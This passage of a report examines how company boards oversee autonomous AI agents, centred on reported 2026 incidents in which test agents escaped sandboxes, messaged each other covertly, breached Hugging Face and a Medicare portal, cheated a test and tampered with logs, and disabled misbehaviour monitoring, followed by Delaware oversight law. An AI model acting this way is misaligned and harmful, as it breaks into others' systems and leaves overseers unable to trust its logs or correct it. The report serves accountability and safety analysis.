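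The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose own files are at risk. Real users approve 97% of requests, but this evidence is less clear because most requests are probably harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with approvals switched off, which is more informative.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For instance, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but can run any code in the file.

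Inattention is only partly the user's fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to do their own work while judging the accuracy, safety and possible consequences of each step the agent takes. They can end up reviewing the agent's work in name only, like the doctors who allegedly signed Cigna's denials in batches.

Anthropic responded by replacing most human approvals with a second piece of software, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The company published this result to explain why it was making the software the default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. It also reported that serious harm the user hadn't asked for occurred in 2.4% of sessions with the software and 6.3% of sessions with human approval. That comparison is weaker because it covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and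 users had chosen which method to use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People seem to review AI agents' work better when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, against 3% of its requests for single actions. Many of those who reject a plan may just want the work done differently, so the 39% figure doesn't show that users would spot a dangerous plan. A company could test this by slipping a dangerous plan in among the real ones.

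## AI company agents that entered outside systems in 2026

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents got into an Australian government website, and OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into another company's servers, and nobody at OpenAI knew until a week after the attack had ended. By comparison, Cruise's engineers knew by the next morning what their car had done.

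OpenAI was training or testing these agents, so they weren't working for customers. Most companies don't train their own models, but the same thing could happen at any company whose agents can reach other people's computers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on a closed test environment to keep them off the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents looked for answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

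The dates in this table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which the company published on 26 August:

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages in an internal software store, and reached the internet | Around 26 May, one team noticed some messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the store | An alert went off; staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test needn't stop |
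| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Nobody noticed |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | Went deeper into OpenAI's own systems | A new alert led OpenAI to link its agents to the attack, and it told Hugging Face |
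| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI's agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some of its private software. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

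The entry for 27 June is the most awkward for OpenAI. Staff on call that day knew that agents were using the software store as a message board, but OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the message board or what it meant. So the information stopped a level or two above the people on call, far below the board of directors.

Two OpenAI employees had also warned top executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time. Both the warning and the reply come from emails seen by The New York Times, whose report DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes such concerns seriously.

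The best outside check on OpenAI's account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, wrote it after spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs. A board of directors that relied on those logs would have had the same problem as a manager who relies on an agent's own report.

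The three investigators set out to understand how the models behaved. They did not investigate who in management knew what, so OpenAI is still the main source on that question.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked another internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then got into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

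Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released to parliament in November:

1. The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time, which was still 18 June in the United States.
2. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally. The team found it while searching old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack.
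3. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address meant for security tips from the public.
4. Staff at the agency opened the email about 36 hours later, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.
5. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email had arrived.
6. The public found out around 23 September.

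The government went 83 days without a warning. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, and at least 29 passed afterwards. The dates most often quoted, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart because one is in US time and the other in Australian time.

OpenAI published its long technical report on Hugging Face during those 29 days. Its security team had recorded the Medicare incident two weeks earlier, but a director who read only that report would not have learned about it.

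Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the break-in might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

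His explanation is plausible. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records, at more than $500,000 a day, and has since notified over 100 organisations. But by 10 September OpenAI could describe the weakness, what the agent had read and what it had left on the server. A much shorter message in August would have been useful to Services Australia.

### How the delays compare

Anthropic said its Claude models breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests, the earliest of which dated back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, July 2026). According to DT Next, which gives no dates for either company, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their AI escaped from test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge.

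| Incident | From act to discovery | From discovery to notice | From act to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 10 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | About 14 weeks |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Not dated | Not dated | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google and Meta | Not dated | Not dated | Not dated |

OpenAI dealt with the Hugging Face incident fastest, probably because Hugging Face had already found the attack and disclosed it publicly, which gave OpenAI something to compare its own evidence with. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. No such victim came forward in the Medicare case, and the delay was about nine times as long.

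The table includes only incidents that have been found, and those that take longest to find are the least likely to be in it yet. On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases of agents misbehaving, the earliest from the previous October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said there will be more disclosures but none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*), though he could only have meant incidents OpenAI had found by then.

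Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Australian committee it had reviewed its records and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Before relying on this finding, a director would want to know how much of the record the company had searched and whether the search could have found a case like OpenAI's.

### What a board paper could have contained

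By 30 June, OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet for a month, and another agent had opened the Medicare files 12 days earlier. If OpenAI's managers had written a paper for the board that day, they might still have reported that hacking tests ran in a closed environment and that one alert had come from a test and needed no action, and everyone involved could have believed it.

Better summaries wouldn't have helped with the Medicare incident, because nobody at OpenAI knew about it. The evidence was in the records of the agent's run, much as the refused refund was in the retailer's log, but OpenAI didn't search those records until weeks later. From 11 to 20 July, nobody at OpenAI had found the evidence of the attack on Hugging Face either, so even a director who phoned the head of security every evening would have heard nothing about it.

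Employees had, however, seen the alerts. From a paper on 30 June, before the attack, directors could have learned that agents were passing messages through a channel nobody had approved, and that staff had let the test continue. A director could have asked why without knowing anything about computer security.

Slow discovery also lowers the incident counts that boards receive. Suppose a company's agents cause ten incidents, spread evenly over a 91-day quarter, and the company takes 54 days to find each one. A board paper written on the last day can include only the incidents from the first 37 days, which is about four. Directors would read that there were four incidents, all resolved, when the logs contained six more that the company had not yet found.

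Insurers have long had this problem with accidents that customers haven't reported yet. They estimate the missing claims from how late earlier ones arrived, and set money aside for them. A company could do the same by recording when each incident happened and when somebody found it, and by correcting the figures for past quarters as new cases turn up. If the count for last spring keeps rising, the board knows that this quarter's count is too low as well. The method needs a reasonable number of past incidents, and it can't correct for kinds of incident that the company has never found.

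### What would have shortened the delay

OpenAI now has software that reads the reasoning its models write out while they work and alerts staff to signs of trouble. The company says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack and learning what to look for. The models may also come to write out less of their reasoning, as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has acknowledged, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In October, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) reported incidents in which agents had interfered with the company's monitoring.

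An alert is also useless if the person who receives it lets the test continue, as happened on 27 June. OpenAI's new rules expect staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. In June, staff had traced the alert to real behaviour by the agents, so under this rule they should have paused the test two weeks before the attack.

Stopping the tests might not have been enough to keep the agents off the internet. After the alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the software store offline and repaired the weakness it had found. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. Responders had treated the problem as a software flaw. OpenAI now accepts that such incidents don't fit well into its old categories, and wants its security staff and the people who study model behaviour to handle them together.

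In Medicare's case, the easiest improvement would have been to send the email earlier and to a better address. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now notifies those affected immediately and would support a law requiring companies to report such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Australia is considering such a law, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

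OpenAI has also set deadlines for telling the public about incidents. Any employee can now report a suspected incident to its safety teams. The company publishes simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations, can take longer. So neither deadline would necessarily have applied to the Hugging Face or Medicare incidents. The exception is reasonable because announcing a weakness before the victim has repaired it invites other attackers, but it leaves the worst incidents without a fixed publication date.

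### What is public about OpenAI's board

The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's technical report describes this committee in one sentence, as providing "independent Board-level oversight of OpenAI's safety and security practices". A separate group of managers, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards on new models are adequate and advises the company's leaders.

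The report adds that the investigation and the repairs "have been subject to review" through these bodies. It says staff reported regularly to executives during the response, but doesn't say when anyone told the committee or the full board. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published that date elsewhere, or anything the directors decided. The directors may have heard on 20 July, or they may have learned about it from the news. It is also unclear whether they knew about Medicare in August, when they could have asked why nobody had told Australia.

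The committee probably has its role partly because of California. Attorney General Rob Bonta approved OpenAI's change of corporate structure in 2025 under a binding agreement. The agreement required a committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. A review just before each release would have missed the model that did most of the damage in July, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Directors would have needed reports on internal tests to oversee that model.

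Some warnings about security may have reached OpenAI's board. Five people told Reuters that employees' concerns had gone to executives and directors, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Those concerns were mostly about how many employees could read confidential documents, how carefully the company checked internal software, and whether outsiders could steal secrets. Directors who had heard them would have known that security was weak, but not that agents were reaching outside systems. In the second Boeing case, shareholders lost partly because the warnings directors had read weren't similar enough to what went wrong.

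OpenAI's directors have also heard from three safety researchers the company dismissed in the autumn, who wrote to members of the board asking for safety audits by organisations independent of the company (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı*). A spokesperson said OpenAI fully agreed with the recommendations. Any reply from the directors themselves isn't public. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, had worked on the simulated trading desk described earlier. OpenAI says the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information and that it didn't dismiss them for raising safety concerns. They dispute this, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

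OpenAI twice paused some of its training after these incidents. In July it stopped work on the research model responsible and on others derived from it, and in late September it paused training of its latest models after agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. A board might be expected to make or at least approve such expensive decisions, but OpenAI hasn't said whether its board did.

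### Inquiries and lawsuits

State officials have questioned OpenAI's directors before. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to the company about deaths linked to ChatGPT, and board chair Bret Taylor promised to address their concerns, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). Delaware's attorney general doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the 2026 incidents, though she also reviewed the restructuring.

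California has gone much further. Bonta opened a formal investigation, served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September, and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, but no individual director. It makes two claims:

- OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, because its agents entered other organisations' systems without permission and because it misled the public about how safely it tested them;
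- its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people.

The claim that OpenAI misled the public resembles the one against Zillow. OpenAI allegedly assured people that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. If it gave that assurance, the alerts of June and July are both signs of danger and evidence that the assurance was wrong.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's report differs slightly, saying that the company's own alert on 19 July started the investigation. But that alert showed only that agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI, and the company needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect them to the attack.

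California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, counts more than 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its agents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed attacks. Bonta has complained that the company didn't supply the details he asked for (*Калифорния съди OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out over something every major AI company has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

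The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending each day to search its records. A court could count violations differently and reach a far higher total. But the other remedies are probably a greater threat to OpenAI. They include orders restricting how it tests its models and requiring it to give up any profits it made unlawfully. The suit could also produce the missing evidence about the board, since the state can ask the OpenAI Foundation for documents that its safety committee received.

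Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of further incidents, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The groups want court orders, not damages.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September, according to Axios (*OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, an official confirmed to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Neither inquiry has published findings about what the companies' directors knew.

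### The White House accord and outside assessors

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

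The accord follows the model of financial reporting, where outside auditors check a company's accounts and a committee of directors oversees the work. This would be a real change for a company whose board has no safety committee, but OpenAI already had such a committee in July, and it made no visible difference to how quickly anyone found the attack. Having a committee matters less than which facts it receives and whether the auditor can look for incidents that managers don't know about.

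In November OpenAI gave the first details of how it would meet its commitment to independent assessments. It signed agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

- Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess the behaviour and monitoring of models during OpenAI's largest training run of this kind.
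- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests of how models behave after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI trains them.

The assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers who built them. This gives them far more access than an auditor gets when checking that a policy exists, and METR's assessment covers the kind of internal activity that went wrong in July. But Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property, according to Inc. Russia. An incident outside the agreed periods could stay hidden, as the Medicare incident did.

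Anthropic has made a similar arrangement with METR, whose staff get much the same access as Anthropic's employees, except to certain secrets such as the design of its models.

OpenAI says the assessors will publish reports, so its directors will be able to read them. It hasn't announced that any assessor will report to the Safety and Security Committee, and Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. At a listed American company, the financial auditor reports directly to the board's audit committee, so that managers don't decide what the directors hear.

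## Oversight claims against directors in Delaware

Delaware directors would probably owe no damages for an AI agent's lawbreaking they never heard about, but would be at serious risk of liability if they heard and did nothing. This is a prediction, since no Delaware court seems to have decided a claim over directors' failure to oversee AI risk by late November. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported no such decisions in May, and lawyers at Akerman wrote in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that there were still no final ones. The Court of Chancery has ruled on false claims about what a company's AI could do, but that was a fraud case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026).

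Still, the court has dealt with software that acts on its own, though it didn't call it AI. MCAS was an autonomous system, and the 2021 Boeing ruling applied the ordinary test. The Regions case is closer to the retailer's refund agent. Regions, a bank, charged illegal overdraft fees on purchases that customers could afford when the bank approved them. Banks normally leave such charges to software. In November 2019 the bank's former general counsel sent its board a draft lawsuit alleging that Regions had fired him partly for objecting to illegal fees. The board hired outside lawyers to investigate, but the bank kept charging the fees, according to Casemine's *Strict Limits on Interlocutory Appeals from Caremark Demand‑Futility Rulings*.

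Shareholders sued, and in September 2025 the Court of Chancery let their oversight claim go forward. One reason, according to an order published by Delaware Courts, was a federal regulator's finding that Regions could have stopped in 2019 but intentionally delayed. The state's supreme court declined to hear an early appeal.

### Four versions of a lending agent

Suppose a Delaware bank lets an AI agent decide personal loan applications, and the agent sometimes refuses people because of their spending patterns but writes that their income is too low. Federal law requires lenders to give the people they refuse the specific reasons. Patrick Meson, a corporate lawyer, notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau doesn't accept generic checklist answers from lenders that use AI, even if another company built the model.

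| Version | What happens | Part of the oversight test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad loans | The agent lawfully lends to people who can't repay, and the bank loses $80 million | None, because this is business risk | The court dismisses the claim |
| No reports | The agent sends false reasons, and nobody reports to the board on lending law | Failure to set up a reporting system | The claim goes forward |
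| Ignored audit | Auditors tell the board that the bank's monitoring misses false letters, and the board does nothing | Conscious failure to act on a warning | The claim probably goes forward |
| False reassurance | The agent sends false reasons while every quarterly report shows compliance | Neither part | The court dismisses the claim |

A claim that goes forward has only survived a motion to dismiss. The shareholders would still have to prove bad faith.

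With the bad loans, the directors' misjudgment of the agent wouldn't matter much, because lending too freely is lawful. The answer changes if they knew the agent was breaking the law and kept it running because the profits exceeded the likely fines. The Regions shareholders made this kind of claim too, and the judge hasn't yet ruled on it, according to the supreme court's order, also published by Delaware Courts.

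If the board received no reports, the result depends on how central the law is to the business. Lending law is probably mission-critical for a bank, so a judge would look for the board-level monitoring that Blue Bell allegedly lacked. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery let a claim of this type proceed in a case involving the drug company Teligent, which allegedly had no system for reporting to its board (Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026)). The bank's directors wouldn't need a report on AI, however. If their audit committee received a yearly report on lending law that never mentioned the agent, they would still have a reporting system, though a poor one, and the claim would probably fail. The retailer's directors would be safer still, because refund law is less central to a retailer than lending law is to a bank.

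The case in which directors ignored an audit is harder. Suppose the auditors gave the monitoring software 100 letters they knew were false, and it caught 20. The directors could reply that this showed a weak control but no violation of the law. That would be harder to argue if the auditors had also found false reasons in letters to real applicants. The claim against the Regions directors survived even though they had at least hired lawyers, which is more than these directors did.

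Most real boards do something, and the rulings pull in different directions on how much is enough. In the second Boeing case, directors were protected because managers were working on the false stamps, even though two years of work hadn't reduced them. In January 2026 the same court took a stricter view of eXp World Holdings, a real estate brokerage. Cadwalader's *Court Of Chancery Opens The Door For Expanded Caremark Liability* (2026) sets out the shareholders' allegations:

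- Two senior agents had drugged and assaulted other agents at company events since at least 2018.
- By April 2022 one director had received reports from about 20 agents. He or she warned the board several times and recommended an independent investigator.
- The board chose an internal investigation, which changed little. A board committee later declined to nominate that director for re-election.

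Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick let the claim against the eXp directors proceed, although they could say they had responded, because their efforts could plausibly have been "nominal, tainted by deliberate heel-dragging" and accompanied by concealment. As in Boeing, the court was ruling on allegations. The Boeing ruling would probably protect the bank's board if it ordered a repair to its monitoring and the repair failed, but eXp would be more relevant if directors ordered the repair to gain time while managers hid the false letters.

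In the last version, the monitoring software checks that each letter contains a reason, which 99.6% do, but not whether the reason is true. Directors may rely in good faith on such reports, and these directors have had no warning of a problem. In Teligent, the separate claim that directors had ignored red flags failed because they hadn't been fully informed. The bank would still have to answer to its applicants and regulators. In July 2025, for example, Massachusetts settled a case against a student loan company over AI lending models that disadvantaged applicants by race and immigration status.

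### When the monitoring itself fails

The bank's monitoring is also software, a situation that Pierluigi Matera, a visiting professor at Boston University, addresses in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He argues that AI changes how directors prove their good faith but not the standard they have to meet. Directors must make a real effort to have somebody test the system, review it regularly and bring problems to them, but they needn't understand a model's inner workings or prevent every error.

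Companies increasingly use AI to look for violations and sort internal complaints, so software helps determine which warnings a board sees. Matera accepts that directors can't consciously ignore a warning that never appeared, but he thinks signs that the monitoring is failing can themselves be red flags. These signs include falling accuracy, a drop in alerts, or clean results while regulators and whistleblowers are complaining. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, he adds alert rates that stay unchanged for no clear reason.

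The standard for oversight claims seems to be the same whether software or people acted. Nothing in the Boeing or Regions rulings suggests that directors would have faced an easier or harder test if people had done what the software did.

His idea about red flags is good advice, but it is less certain as law. One difficulty is that the signs are ambiguous. Suppose the bank's monitoring flagged 400 letters in January and 40 in June:

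| | False letters | Share caught | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| June, if the agent has improved | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| June, if the monitoring has failed | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |

The board would see the same 40 alerts whether or not the software still worked. Auditors could check by giving it 200 letters they knew were false. It would catch about 80 if it still worked and about 8 if it didn't. A fall in alerts is therefore a reason to order this test, but it isn't, on its own, such a clear warning that ignoring it implies bad faith. A test result of 8 in 200, a catch rate of 4%, might be clear enough.

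The precedents also support his argument less than he suggests. He writes that liability in *Stone v. Ritter* depended on a failure to respond to repeated violations, but AmSouth's directors won that case, which supports the rule protecting directors who receive false reassurance. In the second Boeing case, directors did read that the company's efforts against false stamps weren't working, but that wasn't enough for liability either. Regions and eXp support his argument better, because the warnings in those cases came from people outside the ordinary reporting line.

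A worse problem is that directors who cared only about their own liability might prefer not to have the monitoring tested. The main difference between the ignored audit and the false reassurance is that in the ignored audit, somebody tested the monitoring and told the board. Matera answers that a board can't rely on a system forever without reviewing it. A judge could adopt that view, but would have to look harder at whether a reporting system works than Delaware courts have so far been willing to.

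### Do directors have to understand the system?

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, argue that under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors' decisions, even bad ones, because directors are the main decision-makers, and that this reason weakens when a system that nobody on the board understands does much of the deciding. They write that deference becomes "difficult to sustain" where directors neither understand nor supervise the system.

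Some commentators compare an autonomous AI system to an adviser with a conflict of interest. In a case involving the food company Del Monte, a Delaware court faulted directors for relying on conflicted bankers without questioning them properly. An AI vendor may also have its own interests. For instance, a vendor that earned a fee on every approved loan would have a reason to build a model that approves more loans.

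That comparison is convincing, but existing law already covers much of it, since directors can rely on outside advisers only if the company chose them with reasonable care. The premise about authorship is less convincing. It fits a board that approves a takeover because a model recommended it, but not a $5,000 loan, which no director would have decided on even before the bank had an agent. The bank's directors decided to use the agent, and that decision can be theirs even if they don't know how a language model works, just as they can approve a chemical plant without knowing chemistry. They do need to know what the agent may decide, how often it is wrong and who can stop it.

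Montagnani and Passador say they aren't proposing new duties or trying to weaken the business judgment rule. Even if Delaware courts accepted their argument, directors might pay little more in damages. Without deference, a judge would examine the decision more closely, but an exculpation clause would still protect directors from damages if they had only been careless. The argument would matter more to officers, or to shareholders who want a court to stop a deal.

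They also worry that boards will produce paperwork instead of exercising judgment, which they call "rituals of verification", a phrase from the sociologist Michael Power. Yet much of what they would accept as proof of real supervision is also paperwork, such as audit trails, records of deliberation and written procedures for handling strange outputs. A committee could produce all of these after a five-minute discussion, just as Cigna's doctors allegedly signed denials without opening the files.

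### If the software is better than the people checking it

By contrast, Fagan (2026) argues that directors will eventually have little left to check. He makes the argument in passing in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, which is mostly about who should own AI that has no identifiable owner. Nobody expects an accountant to redo a spreadsheet's arithmetic by hand. Once software is better than a company's tax specialists, Fagan argues, directors could fulfill their duty by making sure it stays better, perhaps just by confirming that the company has updated it.

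He has a point about checking every decision, since a tired employee who rereads a million letters may add more mistakes than they remove. But his argument holds only if the board knows the software is better, and somebody has to measure that by other means. This is easy for arithmetic, because there is one right answer and the spreadsheet will calculate it the same way tomorrow. For loan refusals, experts have to read the files to judge the reasons given. Updating the software doesn't settle whether it is better, since an update can make a model worse.

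An agent that makes fewer mistakes than staff may still create new legal risk. Suppose the bank's staff used to give a wrong reason in 2% of letters and the agent does so in 0.5%. In a million letters, that cuts the mistakes from 20,000 to 5,000. But if the staff's mistakes were scattered and nearly all of the agent's concern older applicants, the bank may face a discrimination claim that it didn't face before.

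Fagan also says directors may trust subordinates, human or algorithmic, as long as they have good reason to, citing *Allis-Chalmers*. *Caremark* still allowed this trust but also required an information system. So his argument supports moving people from rereading every letter to the different and probably smaller job of testing samples and known violations.

### From discovery to settlement

Shareholders who learn about the false letters from a newspaper can't immediately see the bank's files. Their suit would normally go through four stages.

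Stockholders first use section 220 to ask for board materials, and must show some credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. Before then, a judge could order a company to hand over emails and managers' documents if the formal papers didn't answer the question. The statute now lists what counts as books and records, and emails, dashboards and system logs aren't on the list. For an oversight claim, the most useful items on it are the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials that directors received in connection with actions they took.

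There are two main exceptions. If the company has no minutes or similar basic records, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. A shareholder can also get other specific records by showing a compelling need and proving by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. The Delaware Supreme Court has since upheld a ruling that the advertising company Trade Desk didn't have to hand over directors' emails about its move to Nevada (Law360's *Del. Justices Back Trade Desk In Nevada Records Fight*).

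The change matters a great deal for autonomous systems, because shareholders can find out what directors read but not what the software did. If the bank's board received no reports, shareholders need only the minutes, which never mention lending law. If the board received false reassurance, shareholders will get the reassuring reports but not the bank's logs that contradict them. UnitedHealth's shareholders probably can't get papers that went only to its internal AI Review Board either, because it isn't a committee of directors.

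Shareholders may have trouble getting a quarterly update that directors read but did not act on, even one containing a warning, because it might not count as material connected with an action the directors took. Judges may not read that phrase so strictly, and the minutes might mention the update anyway. But the 2021 Boeing ruling relied on emails to and between directors, which shareholders would find much harder to get today.

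**Demand on the board.** Shareholders can usually sue without first asking the board to do so if at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability, but they must show this from the records they already have. In August 2025, in the second Boeing case, the judge held that shareholders drafting a complaint had to rely on what they had obtained under section 220 and couldn't use another lawsuit to get more (Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit*, 2025). These shareholders had a weak case for an exception because they had earlier dropped a suit for records after conceding that Boeing had given them "more than enough information" (Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility*).

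In a motion to dismiss, the directors ask the judge to end the case on the complaint alone. Most of the law on oversight claims comes from rulings on these motions. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the court looks at what the board was told, whether that information pointed to an obvious violation or a specific disaster, and how directors and managers responded. AI may create richer records for judging directors, as Matera expects, but most of those records are logs, which shareholders normally can't see until their case survives this motion.

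If the claim survives, the directors face questioning under oath and the bank has to hand over internal records. Most defendants prefer to settle, and their insurers usually pay. Meta's shareholders sought $8 billion from its directors and officers, alleging that they had let the company break a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. The trial opened on 16 July 2025. It may have been Delaware's first trial of an oversight claim involving a public company's director, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled the next day, before the judge ruled.

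Blue Bell's directors went through a full trial, which ended in March 2026, 11 years after the listeria outbreak. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) calls it the first oversight trial and predicts that the directors will very probably win, although their testimony about how the company reported problems surprised the court. No ruling seems to have appeared by late November. The directors may have had less choice than Meta's about going to trial, since Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) describes the company's insurance as skimpy.

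### Officers after McDonald's

In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. The case concerned McDonald's head of human resources, who allegedly ignored signs of sexual harassment at the company. An officer's duty generally covers the part of the business they run, so the bank's chief compliance officer would be responsible for how it monitors compliance with lending law, and its head of technology for how the agent works.

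Officers are much closer to an autonomous system than directors are, and can read its logs, order tests and switch it off. Meson argues that a compliance chief must verify that a monitoring programme works, not just certify that it exists. He is right about the job, but he goes too far in saying that personal exposure to liability begins before the company switches a tool on. An officer may have a duty by then, but an oversight claim also requires bad faith, and a claim for damages requires some harm.

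Under the McDonald's ruling, shareholders who sue an officer over an oversight failure must still show that the officer knowingly neglected oversight or ignored a red flag. They can also sue officers for gross negligence, because exculpation clauses don't protect officers in derivative suits.

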